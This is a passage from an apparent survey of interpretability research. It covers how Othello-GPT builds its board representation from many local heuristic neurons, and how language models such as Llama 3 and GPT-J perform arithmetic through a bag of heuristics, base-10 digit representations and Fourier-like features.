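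In 2025, researchers extended the experiment to seven language models, which they trained on Othello games. The models predicted next moves well when they had enough training games. The researchers then tried to match each model's internal representations to positions on the board without using any examples of correct matches, and got 99% right in the best cases. The models had also learned similar features, so the original finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. But learning the board's fixed layout, such as that D4 is next to E4, is much easier than learning the colour of its discs, which changes with every move, such as who holds D4 after 30 moves. Because the models were trained on Othello, the replication is also not evidence that a model trained on ordinary text keeps track of the situations it reads about.

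The original experiments established that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board and uses that representation to choose moves, at least through much of the game. They did not show how the network computes the board. Nanda and colleagues could explain only the easy part, how it detects that a square is empty. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to later positions, and a probe reading the residual stream right after those heads separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

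The colours are harder to work out. A person would update the board after each move, which takes up to 59 updates, each depending on the one before. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't do these one after another in a single forward pass. It could have learned a short procedure that handles many moves at once, or it could add up many local rules about small parts of the board. Researchers who examined its neurons from 2024 onwards found many such local rules.

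## Othello reconsidered: many local rules, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, four researchers in a summer training programme led by Neel Nanda posted an interim report on how Othello-GPT computes the board. In their account, the early layers turn a list of moves into the board representation that Nanda and colleagues had read and edited with linear probes, and the later layers turn that representation into a set of legal moves. The two stages overlap, but the board mostly settles around layer 5. The group's best guess was that Othello-GPT does both with a bag of independent heuristics, each concerned with a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the network had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

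### The rule for A4

Their most detailed example is neuron 421 in layer 1, or L1N421. (The eight layers are numbered 0 to 7, so layer 1 is the second.) The neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the opponent has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares run inwards from it in a straight line, so the rule amounts to a guess that the new disc captured the discs along that line.

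A working note that accompanies the report, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces the rule through the network:

1. When a player moves to A4, a neuron in layer 0 that responds to that move fires, and its output pushes L1N421 to fire.
2. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information from earlier moves. If someone has already played on B4, they send a strong negative signal to another neuron, L0N377, which keeps it quiet.
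3. If nobody has played on B4, L0N377 fires, and its output suppresses L1N421 strongly enough to outweigh the push from A4.
4. If L1N421 does fire, it writes a fixed vector to the residual stream that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's".

The network seems to check that C4 is occupied, though the note does not trace how. Across 50 games, L1N421 fired whenever a player moved to A4, except in six games where B4 or C4 was still empty.

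In seven other games the neuron fired when it shouldn't have. A disc on A4 can also capture along the edge or along a diagonal, and in those games B4 and C4 were both occupied but at least one belonged to the player about to move. The neuron pushed the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction, and later layers corrected it. In one game, the probe read C4 as the opponent's after layer 2, gave no clear answer after layer 3, and read it correctly after layer 4. In six of the seven games, the probe did not settle on the right answer until layer 3 or 4.

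An exact rule would check that B4 and C4 held discs of the other colour and that the line ended in a disc of the mover's own. L1N421 responds only to whether two squares are occupied, and even where it is right, it does only part of the computation. On the move the note examines most closely, L1N421 accounts for about 37% of the shift in C4 between layers 0 and 1, and A4's arrival accounts for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains 20 to 25% of the shift. Two other neurons supply about another 30% of what the layer's MLP contributes. Both also fire on few moves and push several squares in the same line the same way.

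The group reported that this rule does not carry over to the same pattern shifted elsewhere on the board, as you would expect if the network had learned the geometry of one spot instead of a procedure for capturing. They also tracked the probe's reading of all 64 squares across layers and found that the network repeatedly raised and lowered its estimates in layers 0 to 4, as it would if many fallible rules were contributing to them. This evidence is weaker because they trained the probe on layer 6 and applied it to every layer, so some of the changes could come from a probe that doesn't fit the earlier layers. The group left it to future work to verify that the network computes the rest of the board with similar rules.

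The mechanism for detecting empty squares looks tidier, though it also has some redundancy. For every square except the four in the centre, one neuron in layer 0 fires exactly when a player moves there, and separate attention heads carry forward the move made one turn ago, two turns ago and probably further back. The redundancy appears in *othello gpt 1* (2025), Alfred Wong's study of a network that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. After the first attention layer, a probe could identify the empty squares almost perfectly, yet much of the output of one head two layers later still marked whether the single square D5 was empty. Wong could explain how the head did this but not why the network needed it.

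### Neurons that recognize legal moves

The group got more regular results for the second job, getting from the board to the legal moves. Each combination of square, direction and length of the captured run is a separate pattern that makes a move legal. For example, three lines lead away from a corner, and the captured run on each can be one to six discs long, so 18 patterns can make a corner move legal. The whole board has 1,036 such patterns.

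The group treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is "on" when its activation passes a threshold, and looked for groups of patterns that it detects. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often a pattern is present when the neuron is on) and recall $R$ (how often the neuron is on when a pattern is present):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across 60,000 board states, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for some group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Those in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%. A rare pattern adds little to its group's score, so a neuron could miss one and still score above 0.99.

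A neuron can match a pattern without affecting the network's output, so the group also switched these neurons off. Silencing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of the other squares by 0.03%. The effect was specific to the right square but small, and it would have been far larger if the network had relied on one neuron per pattern. Several neurons often cover the same pattern, and a move may be legal along several lines at once, so the rest of the network can make up most of the loss.

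In layer 7, silencing a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move, by 15% on average. According to the group, the best prediction on random games gives every legal move the same probability, and the last layer lowers the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too much.

Some neurons follow cruder rules. Several respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count helps predict legal moves because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves, while edges and corners are often legal near the end. Illegal squares next to an occupied square also tend to get higher logits than other illegal squares, as they would if the network had learned that a legal move always touches another disc, though touching a disc is far from enough to make a move legal.

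### How much do single neurons explain?

The neuron-by-neuron description leaves out what components do together. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar described more general rules. Each specifies a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc that ends the run, which is much closer to the actual rule of the game than L1N421 is. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar also identified circuits that carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to the next, and these are not local rules. If that is right, studying only single neurons will miss part of how the model computes the board.

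In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), He, Ge and colleagues had described something similar in a single position. White had just played and flipped a disc, and specific attention heads combined the board state from earlier moves with the latest change to represent the nearby squares correctly. They studied particular inputs and did not claim to understand the network in general. Wong's probes on the smaller board also recovered the previous position almost as accurately as the current one, so the information for a step-by-step update is available.

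Eight layers are too few to replay a whole game one move at a time, but these findings suggest that the network could instead update the board it had already computed for the previous move.

### What a fixed depth allows

A reply under the 2024 report explained why a transformer can't take this shortcut. Write $B_t$ for the board after move $t$, $m_t$ for the move itself, and $U$ for the rule that places a disc and flips the captured ones. The update is

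$$B_t = U(B_{t-1}, m_t)$$

and it needs $B_{t-1}$ before it can start. Inside a transformer, the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell+1$ depends only on the current and earlier positions as they stood after layer $\ell$:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If the network finishes computing the board at layer 5 for every move, the finished board from the previous move is first readable at layer 6, too late to help compute the current board at layer 5. A component that worked out the flips exactly would need its own outputs from earlier moves as inputs, but a transformer cannot feed a layer's output back into the same layer within a forward pass.

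A network could avoid this by finishing each board one layer after the previous one, but it would then need a layer for each move. Wong calculated that the 6 × 6 game would need 31 layers. His network had eight, and its accuracy levelled off after about five layers.

So whatever the network retrieves about past positions must be only partly computed, which in Othello-GPT seems to mean "probably right". Neuron L1N421 fits this description well. It doesn't check who owns B4 and C4, which the network has not yet computed reliably at layer 1.

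This is a plausibility argument, and the person making it did not claim a proof. They considered whether the network could finish one half of the board and then the other, but thought this would waste capacity whenever play was confined to one region. They also doubted that a rule that works at any position would save much. The network has to test every square in the same forward pass, so it needs many copies of the test anyway, and separate neurons for separate squares may use no more capacity. Someone may still find a neater scheme that fits in eight layers. But the textbook procedure was never available to the network, so its absence tells you little about whether training prefers heuristics.

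The number of neurons matters as well as the number of layers. Othello-GPT has 2,048 MLP neurons in each of its layers, or 16,384 in total, which is more than 15 for each of the 1,036 legal-move patterns. The 2024 group themselves worried that the network might be much too large for its task, and thought that a smaller one might have to learn shared features or even a real algorithm.

Another reply compared the network to the standard circuits that add two numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each gate performs a simple local operation, and someone inspecting the gates one at a time would see no procedure for addition. But a short description generates the whole circuit, for numbers of any length. On this view, a list of local rules counts as an algorithm if a short description generates it.

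By that standard, the two halves of Othello-GPT differ. The one-sentence definition of a legal move generates all 1,036 patterns, so neurons that detected every pattern exactly would together implement that definition in parallel, much as one formula describes the neurons that add numbers modulo a prime. The 2024 group found neurons that come close to this for most patterns. The half that builds the board has no such description so far. L1N421's rule is wrong on some boards, and the group could not extend it to other squares.

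### Searching for rules automatically

Earlier work had traced one neuron by hand and matched 610 against a fixed list of patterns, leaving most of the network unexamined. In 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, whose authors included two of the original four researchers, extended the search to every neuron by fitting a decision tree to each. A tree sorts board positions into groups with yes-or-no tests, such as whether a given square is empty, and predicts the neuron's activation from the group. The trees could use the status of every square, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. The researchers fitted the trees, which were at most four tests deep, on 6,000 games.

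In layer 5, the decision trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Fits were best in layers 5 and 6, where the network picks out legal moves, and worse in the earlier layers, which build the network's representation of the board. The count includes neurons with nearly 30% of their variation unexplained, but some neurons with clear rules will have scored badly because the trees were only four tests deep. For example, a move that captures three discs in one line depends on five squares (one empty, three of the opponent's and one of the player's own).

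When the researchers replaced whole layers of these rule-like neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

For a finer test, they chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They silenced the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal with the effect where only the other did. The results below leave out the 12 squares around the centre, where the method worked less well.

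| Effect of silencing the neurons for one pattern | Move legal by that pattern | Move legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly do some of what their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the researchers removed every neuron that the method had linked to the pattern. They concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. They had also assumed that single neurons are the right unit to study, but they acknowledge that groups of neurons or attention heads may perform computations that no single neuron shows.

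### One board for several games

The network's representation of the board is much more orderly than the rules that produce it. The same study trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 5, erased the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, about what random guessing among three labels would give. At that layer, the network seems to hold a single linear copy of the board, which the later layers share.

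*MetaOthello* tested whether this board survives a change in the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of games, with 20 million random games of each kind. One partner was always a variant:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line.
- In DelFlank, a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs, and captured discs leave the board.
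- In Iago, the rules are those of ordinary Othello but the researchers scrambled which token stands for which square.

The networks that played two games mostly used one shared internal board instead of a separate board for each game. Editing that board during a game of NoMidFlip or DelFlank worked nearly as well with the probe directions for ordinary Othello as with the variant's own. For Iago, the two sets of directions had an average similarity of about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors treated the same way.

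Sharing a board between two games causes a problem when the same list of moves is legal in both but leads to different positions. This happens often with ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, and the network handles it with a small circuit in the middle layers. Counting from 1, the MLP in layer 4 writes a signal on the squares where the two games disagree and almost nothing on the others. One attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on, and the layer 5 MLP uses it. The researchers pushed this circuit towards one game or the other before any move had settled which game it was, then measured the probability on moves that only one of the games allows. Ordinary Othello's share of this probability started at 48%, rose to 68% when they pushed one way and fell to 1% when they pushed the other.

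Removing the circuit only lowered the total probability on legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average score over many games would barely reflect this increase, even though the network had lost most of its ability to tell the two rule sets apart.

When a sequence of moves was legal in both Othello and DelFlank, the network settled early on the Othello board. Such sequences were rare, because random DelFlank games soon include a move that Othello forbids. Of 20 million games, the expected number still ambiguous was about 19,500 at move 5 and only 19 at move 10, so tracking both boards for long would hardly have helped the network. Once it had settled on Othello, a probe for the DelFlank board was right on only 67% of squares. Pushing the network towards DelFlank worked in layers 2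 and 3 but had no effect in layer 5.

*MetaOthello* covers one architecture and equal mixtures of two games, and it did not examine how the networks compute their boards. It does show that different flipping rules can feed a common representation, and that a conflict between rules can have a compact, identifiable mechanism even in a network of this kind. Together with the rule neurons, it supports the conclusion that a network can compute a coherent representation from inconsistent local rules. The board in layer 5 is a single, nearly exact representation that later layers use consistently, yet at least some of the computation that produces it consists of many local guesses that contradict and correct one another. Because a probe reads only the resulting board, an accurate readout is not evidence that the network computed the board in an orderly way.

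The coherence also depends on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study by Vafa and colleagues of networks trained on random games and on championship games. The championship network treated the same position differently when the players had reached it by different openings, and replacing even a small fraction of moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games.

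Cao and colleagues found that the network trained on random games gives more probability to illegal moves as a game goes on, with the total reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is a stricter measure than the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, which counts only the network's top choice. The 2024 group had suggested that Othello-GPT's rare errors might come from unusual positions that its heuristics handle badly. Tracing an illegal move back to a rule that misfired, and that no later layer corrected, would test this directly, but the group left that for future work.

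## Arithmetic in language models as a collection of number rules, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who looked inside language models found many rules about numbers, each covering only some of the possible arithmetic problems, instead of the textbook procedure. Othello-GPT has too few layers for the textbook procedure, but Llama 3 8B has 32, which is easily enough to subtract one three-digit number from another, since that takes at most three dependent steps.

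### Where the result appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how four models with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters process sums, focusing mainly on GPT-J. They applied activation patching to one attention or MLP layer at a time, on questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", and scored the effects with the formula that Nikankin and colleagues later reused.

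In GPT-J, the first MLP layer had a large effect on the answer at the tokens of the two numbers. At the last token of the question, attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 mattered most. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that early layers process each number where it appears, attention copies the numbers and the operator to the end of the question, and later MLP layers compute the result there.

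To test the last part, they compared questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, because the numbers differ. Swapping a component that carries only the result should have almost none, because both results are 32. They calculated what share of the total effect belongs to a set of MLP layers $S$:

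$$\text{RI}(S) = \frac{\sum_{m \in S} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}{\sum_{m} \log(\text{IE}(m) + 1)}$$

$\text{IE}(m)$ is the effect of swapping MLP layer $m$, and the denominator sums over every MLP layer at every token. The MLP layers in the second half of GPT-J, at the last token, had a share of 40.2% when the results differed and 4.4% when they matched. The attention layers with the largest effects were the same in both cases, as expected if they carry the numbers.

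Those late MLP layers mattered much less for other questions. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. For facts, the largest effect was in early layers at the subject's tokens, as Meng and colleagues also found. The late layers became more important as a model learned to calculate. Pythia-2.8b was poor at questions with three numbers, but fine-tuning raised its accuracy to about 40% and the late layers' share from 13.5% to 24.7%.

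These experiments locate the calculation, but they don't show whether the late layers store answers, run a procedure or apply rules.

### About 200 neurons per layer

In October 2024, Nikankin and colleagues examined those late MLP layers in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples, numbers from 0 to 300, and answers that fit in a single token. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, while Pythia-6.9B got 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions.

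The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, whose faithfulness averaged 0.96, needs only six attention heads for each of addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needs 20 and still has the lowest faithfulness, 0.90. Three heads serve all four operations, copying information to the "=" position from the first number, the operator and the second number respectively. Preventing these three tokens from receiving information from earlier ones did not reduce the circuit's performance, so the model doesn't need to combine the two numbers until both have reached the "=" position.

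Before that, the first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.

The researchers then patched the neurons of the middle and late layers one at a time and ranked them by their effect. Faithfulness was high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average activity. Different operations use somewhat different neurons, and on average the sets for two operations shared 54% of their combined neurons.

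### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can recognize. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic depends on a property of only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first is even. It usually adds information that later neurons can use, rather than promoting particular answers.

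A neuron can respond to the range of a result before the network has computed it. In 226 − 68, the rough sizes of the numbers are enough to place the result between 150 and 180. The result must be even because both numbers are even, and their last digits are enough to show that it ends in 8. The tens digit is harder to determine because it depends on whether the units column borrows.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how such rules could add up. In this example, six neurons carry out each rule, and each neuron adds 0.5 to the logits of the answers it promotes.

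| Rule (illustrative) | 158 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Result is even | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Result ends in 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Every rule favours at least three of these candidates, but only 158 satisfies all four. Its lead of 3 gives it odds of about 20 to 1 against each of the others. Without the rule about ending in 8, 158 would tie with 156. Without the rule about even results, its lead over these rivals would stay the same, because every number that ends in 8 is even. A real bag of heuristics contains many more overlapping rules, so removing one usually does less damage than causing a tie.

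### Sorting neurons into types

Nikankin and colleagues looked through the activation patterns and defined five types of heuristic.

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | sums from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | the digits match a template | sums with 6 as the tens digit |
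| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtractions such as 85 − 85, promoting 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is in a small set of unrelated values (division only) | quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

They then tested every important neuron against every rule of these types:

$$\text{score}(n, H) = \frac{|P_H \cap T_k(n)|}{k}, \qquad k = |P_H|$$

To test whether a neuron matched a rule, the researchers counted the prompts that satisfy the rule and took the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. The neuron matched if at least 60% of its top prompts satisfied the rule. For example, 4,216 subtractions of numbers from 0 to 300 have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron matches that rule if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts are among them. For direct heuristics, the researchers ranked prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by the logit that its output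 gives to the right answer.

By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule, and many matched several. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating by hand how many neurons they would wrongly include or leave out. It is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron whose activity was unrelated to the result would score under 0.1 on the rule for 150 to 180, but about 0.5 on the rule for even results, since about half of all results are even. The 91% figure is therefore better evidence that most of these neurons have a recognizable pattern than that the patterns fully describe what they do.

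### Removing the rules

Two experiments tested whether the model depends on these rules. In the first, silencing all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on the sums that the rule covers, and usually by less on other sums. One reason accuracy didn't fall further is that the rules overlap. Another is that some neurons miss cases they should cover, so removing them changes nothing on those sums.

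In the second experiment, the researchers took each sum that the model got right and used only the two numbers and the correct result to list the heuristics that should apply. Silencing the neurons that best matched those heuristics reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. This is the better evidence for a bag of heuristics, because the researchers predicted which neurons a particular sum needs without first measuring their effect on it.

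They also investigated the model's mistakes by comparing 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong sums had more matching rules on average, but those rules gave a slightly smaller total push to the correct answer, either because neurons fired weakly or because their outputs did little to promote that number. The difference was small and the sample was only 100 sums, so this is modest evidence. It fits a system that adds up the contributions of its rules, which can give a wrong answer even when every relevant rule is present.

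### From early training to 70 billion parameters

A bag of heuristics could be left over from early training, or it could have replaced an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues used the public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to look for its heuristics every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The neurons in the final bag of heuristics acquired their roles gradually. At each checkpoint, some neurons followed rules that would later disappear, but the ones that survived to the end already accounted for on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Silencing 25 neurons per layer that matched the heuristics reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint. This should have done little harm early on if the model had first relied on a different method, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism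 that the heuristics replaced.

This analysis doesn't cover the first 23,000 training steps, when the model might have memorized some common sums. The model, Pythia-6.9B, is also bad at arithmetic. Its best score is 75%, on division, but about half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The training run shows that heuristics can appear early and persist, but not whether a model that went on to master subtraction would keep them.

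Llama 3 70B is a better guide to that question, because it gets 99% of subtractions and multiplications right, although it gets only 73% of divisions right, compared with 92% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It had the same kind of circuit, in which a few heads bring the numbers together and MLP layers produce the answer. A probe could read the answer from about layer 39 of 80. Silencing the matching neurons also hurt its arithmetic more than it hurt that of the two older models. The researchers suggest that its bag of heuristics may be more developed because of its size and more modern training. At least between 8 and 70 billion parameters, better arithmetic did not come with an obvious switch to a different method.

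### What the types leave out

About 9% of the important neurons matched none of the types. The researchers could not identify a pattern in these neurons' activation plots. The neurons could follow more complicated rules or take part in a computation that is not visible in any single neuron.

Sorting the neurons by rule also doesn't show whether the rules are independent, since one short formula can describe many such neurons, as it does in the small networks that learn modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues didn't find such a formula for Llama 3, but they weren't looking for one. If Llama 3 had an exact formula, its mistakes would be surprising. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that a shared procedure based on rotation underlies addition in language models.

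The study also covers only numbers that the models read as single tokens, but a model can separate the digits of a number internally even when its tokenizer does not.

### Digits inside a single token

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit, and often not the last. A model that stored each number as a quantity and added the quantities imprecisely would more often be off by 1 or 2.

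They then trained probes to read each digit of a number from the residual stream. For a digit $t$, the probe had to produce a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}_{10}(t) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

The probes recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B, averaged over all but the first few layers, even though each number below 1,000 is a single token in that model. Accuracy was 92% in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. In most other bases accuracy was below 20%, and a probe that decoded the whole number from a single circle was right less than 1% of the time.

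To test whether the model uses these digits, researchers edited one of them in prompts such as "375 + 0 =", aiming for an answer of 325. The model gave the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from a random replacement, and about half of its answers were at or close to the target. The digit code therefore affects the answer, but the many misses mean the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

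Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models also calculate digit by digit. They sorted neurons by how well each neuron's activity distinguishes the one-digit sums in a given column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a neuron that responds similarly to all three is a candidate for the units circuit.

The main experiment swapped the activity of one circuit at a time between two sums. The model was given 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, but the activity of its units neurons was replaced with that recorded on 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. If the units circuit works independently, the model should answer 573, and it often did. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the intended mix of digits in additions without carrying.

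| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

Failed swaps in the larger Llama model usually left the original answer in place. Other mixtures seldom gained much probability in any of the models, so the circuits are fairly specific to their columns. They are also large, since an average of about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the digit circuits, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed for a whole operation.

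Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristic neurons are fragments of digit circuits. For example, a rule for results from 900 to 999 depends only on the hundreds digit, and a rule for even results depends only on the units digit. They plotted the activity of the top neurons in each circuit and found that the rules usually matched the circuit's digit, though this was a small exploratory check. The idea can't explain every rule, because the bag of heuristics for subtraction includes a neuron for divisibility by 8, which depends on all three digits of a three-digit number.

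The swap's result also fits both accounts. Suppose Llama 3 uses a bag of heuristics and a researcher replaces the activity of every neuron sensitive to the units digit. The rules about even numbers and last digits would now favour answers that end in 3, the rules about size would still favour answers near 578, and the rules together would again favour 573. The experiment shows that the rules fall into groups by column, so they are more orderly than a random collection.

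Carrying is a better test of whether the groups form an algorithm, since the carry is the only link between columns in school addition. Baeumel and colleagues took a problem whose answer is 578 and replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens column. If the units circuit passed the carry on, the answer should change to 582. Instead, the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rose the most. The model must handle carries somewhere else, because it adds such numbers correctly, but the experiment doesn't show where. A rule about the size of the sum could handle them, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

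A model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time doesn't have to produce the whole answer in one token. In one such model, Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large circuit for the hundreds digit, which comes first in the answer. They found a smaller one for the tens digit that faded after a few layers, and none for the units. They think the tens circuit may check for a carry. The mechanism thus depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens, as Nikankin and colleagues had warned it might.

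### Symbols, word problems and code

A heuristic such as "the result is between 150 and 180" is narrow because it covers few sums. An early result suggested that such heuristics are not also limited to prompts written in symbols. Stolfo and colleagues compared the 400 most important of the 4,096 output dimensions of one MLP layer in GPT-J, and found that half were the same whether a question used numerals or number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

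Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, repeated the search for heuristic neurons with each sum written in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. They studied Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. In each model, the earliest layer at which a probe could read most answers was the same for all three formats (layer 19 in Llama 3 8B). The most important neurons also overlapped across formats, most strongly among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

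Keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers, with attention and the early layers intact, preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the shared neurons came from large enough sets of top-ranked neurons. Removing only the shared neurons made performance collapse quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

How a problem is written still strongly affects a model's accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75% in symbols and 65% as word problems. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, accuracy was 73% in code and 21% in symbols. The researchers asked whether such failures come from using a different circuit or from using the same circuit badly.

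They collected sums that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols. They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but copying from code worked less consistently. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

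Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. The repairs show that these neurons have the same effect on the answer in every format, but they are weaker evidence about what went wrong in the failed run. In a run that ended in 158, the late neurons already promote 158, so copying their activations into another run should favour 158 whatever caused the original failure. The fault could lie in the earlier layers, for example in how the model processes the operator or combines the numbers.

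The neurons also keep similar but not identical roles. The researchers assigned each shared neuron to families of heuristics, such as those about the range of the result or the digits of one of the numbers. On average, 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats. This share was 53.9% for addition, compared with about 5% if the labels were shuffled, and 20 to 25% for the other operations. By looser measures the assignments agreed more closely, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the families assigned in any two formats. But a family can include different rules, such as different ranges, so this doesn't establish that a neuron follows the same rule in each format.

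The most recent evidence, from *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), uses a different method and covers more model families. In five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, the study identified the connections between components that matter most for each of ten tasks, then tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another.

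The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar when the model had to calculate the answer. When it had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words instead, it used a different circuit. So the circuit depends more on what the model has to do with the numbers than on how the prompt presents them. Circuits for word problems fell somewhere in between, but Qwen3-8B solved only 36.8% of these problems and Llama 3.1 8B only 11.4%.

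Another task was to identify which term of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. A model following the usual rules step by step would have to do this to get the answer. The models usually identified the right term, but neither the circuit for this task nor the one for calculating the answer could fully replace the other. Kisako and colleagues suggest that choosing the order may not be a step in the calculation, and that the models may instead handle several terms at once, from memory or with a bag of heuristics. This is a hypothesis, since the study used one method of finding circuits and scored mainly the first token of each answer.

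## Arithmetic as rotation, and whether the two accounts conflict, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who sorted neurons by the sums they respond to described addition as a collection of narrow rules. Others started from how a model represents numbers and described addition in some of the same models as rotation, much like the procedure small networks learn for addition modulo 113. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism, even though they sound incompatible.

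### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They used the logit lens to record how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the logits of all the numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of numbers at regular intervals. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised those of all the even numbers.

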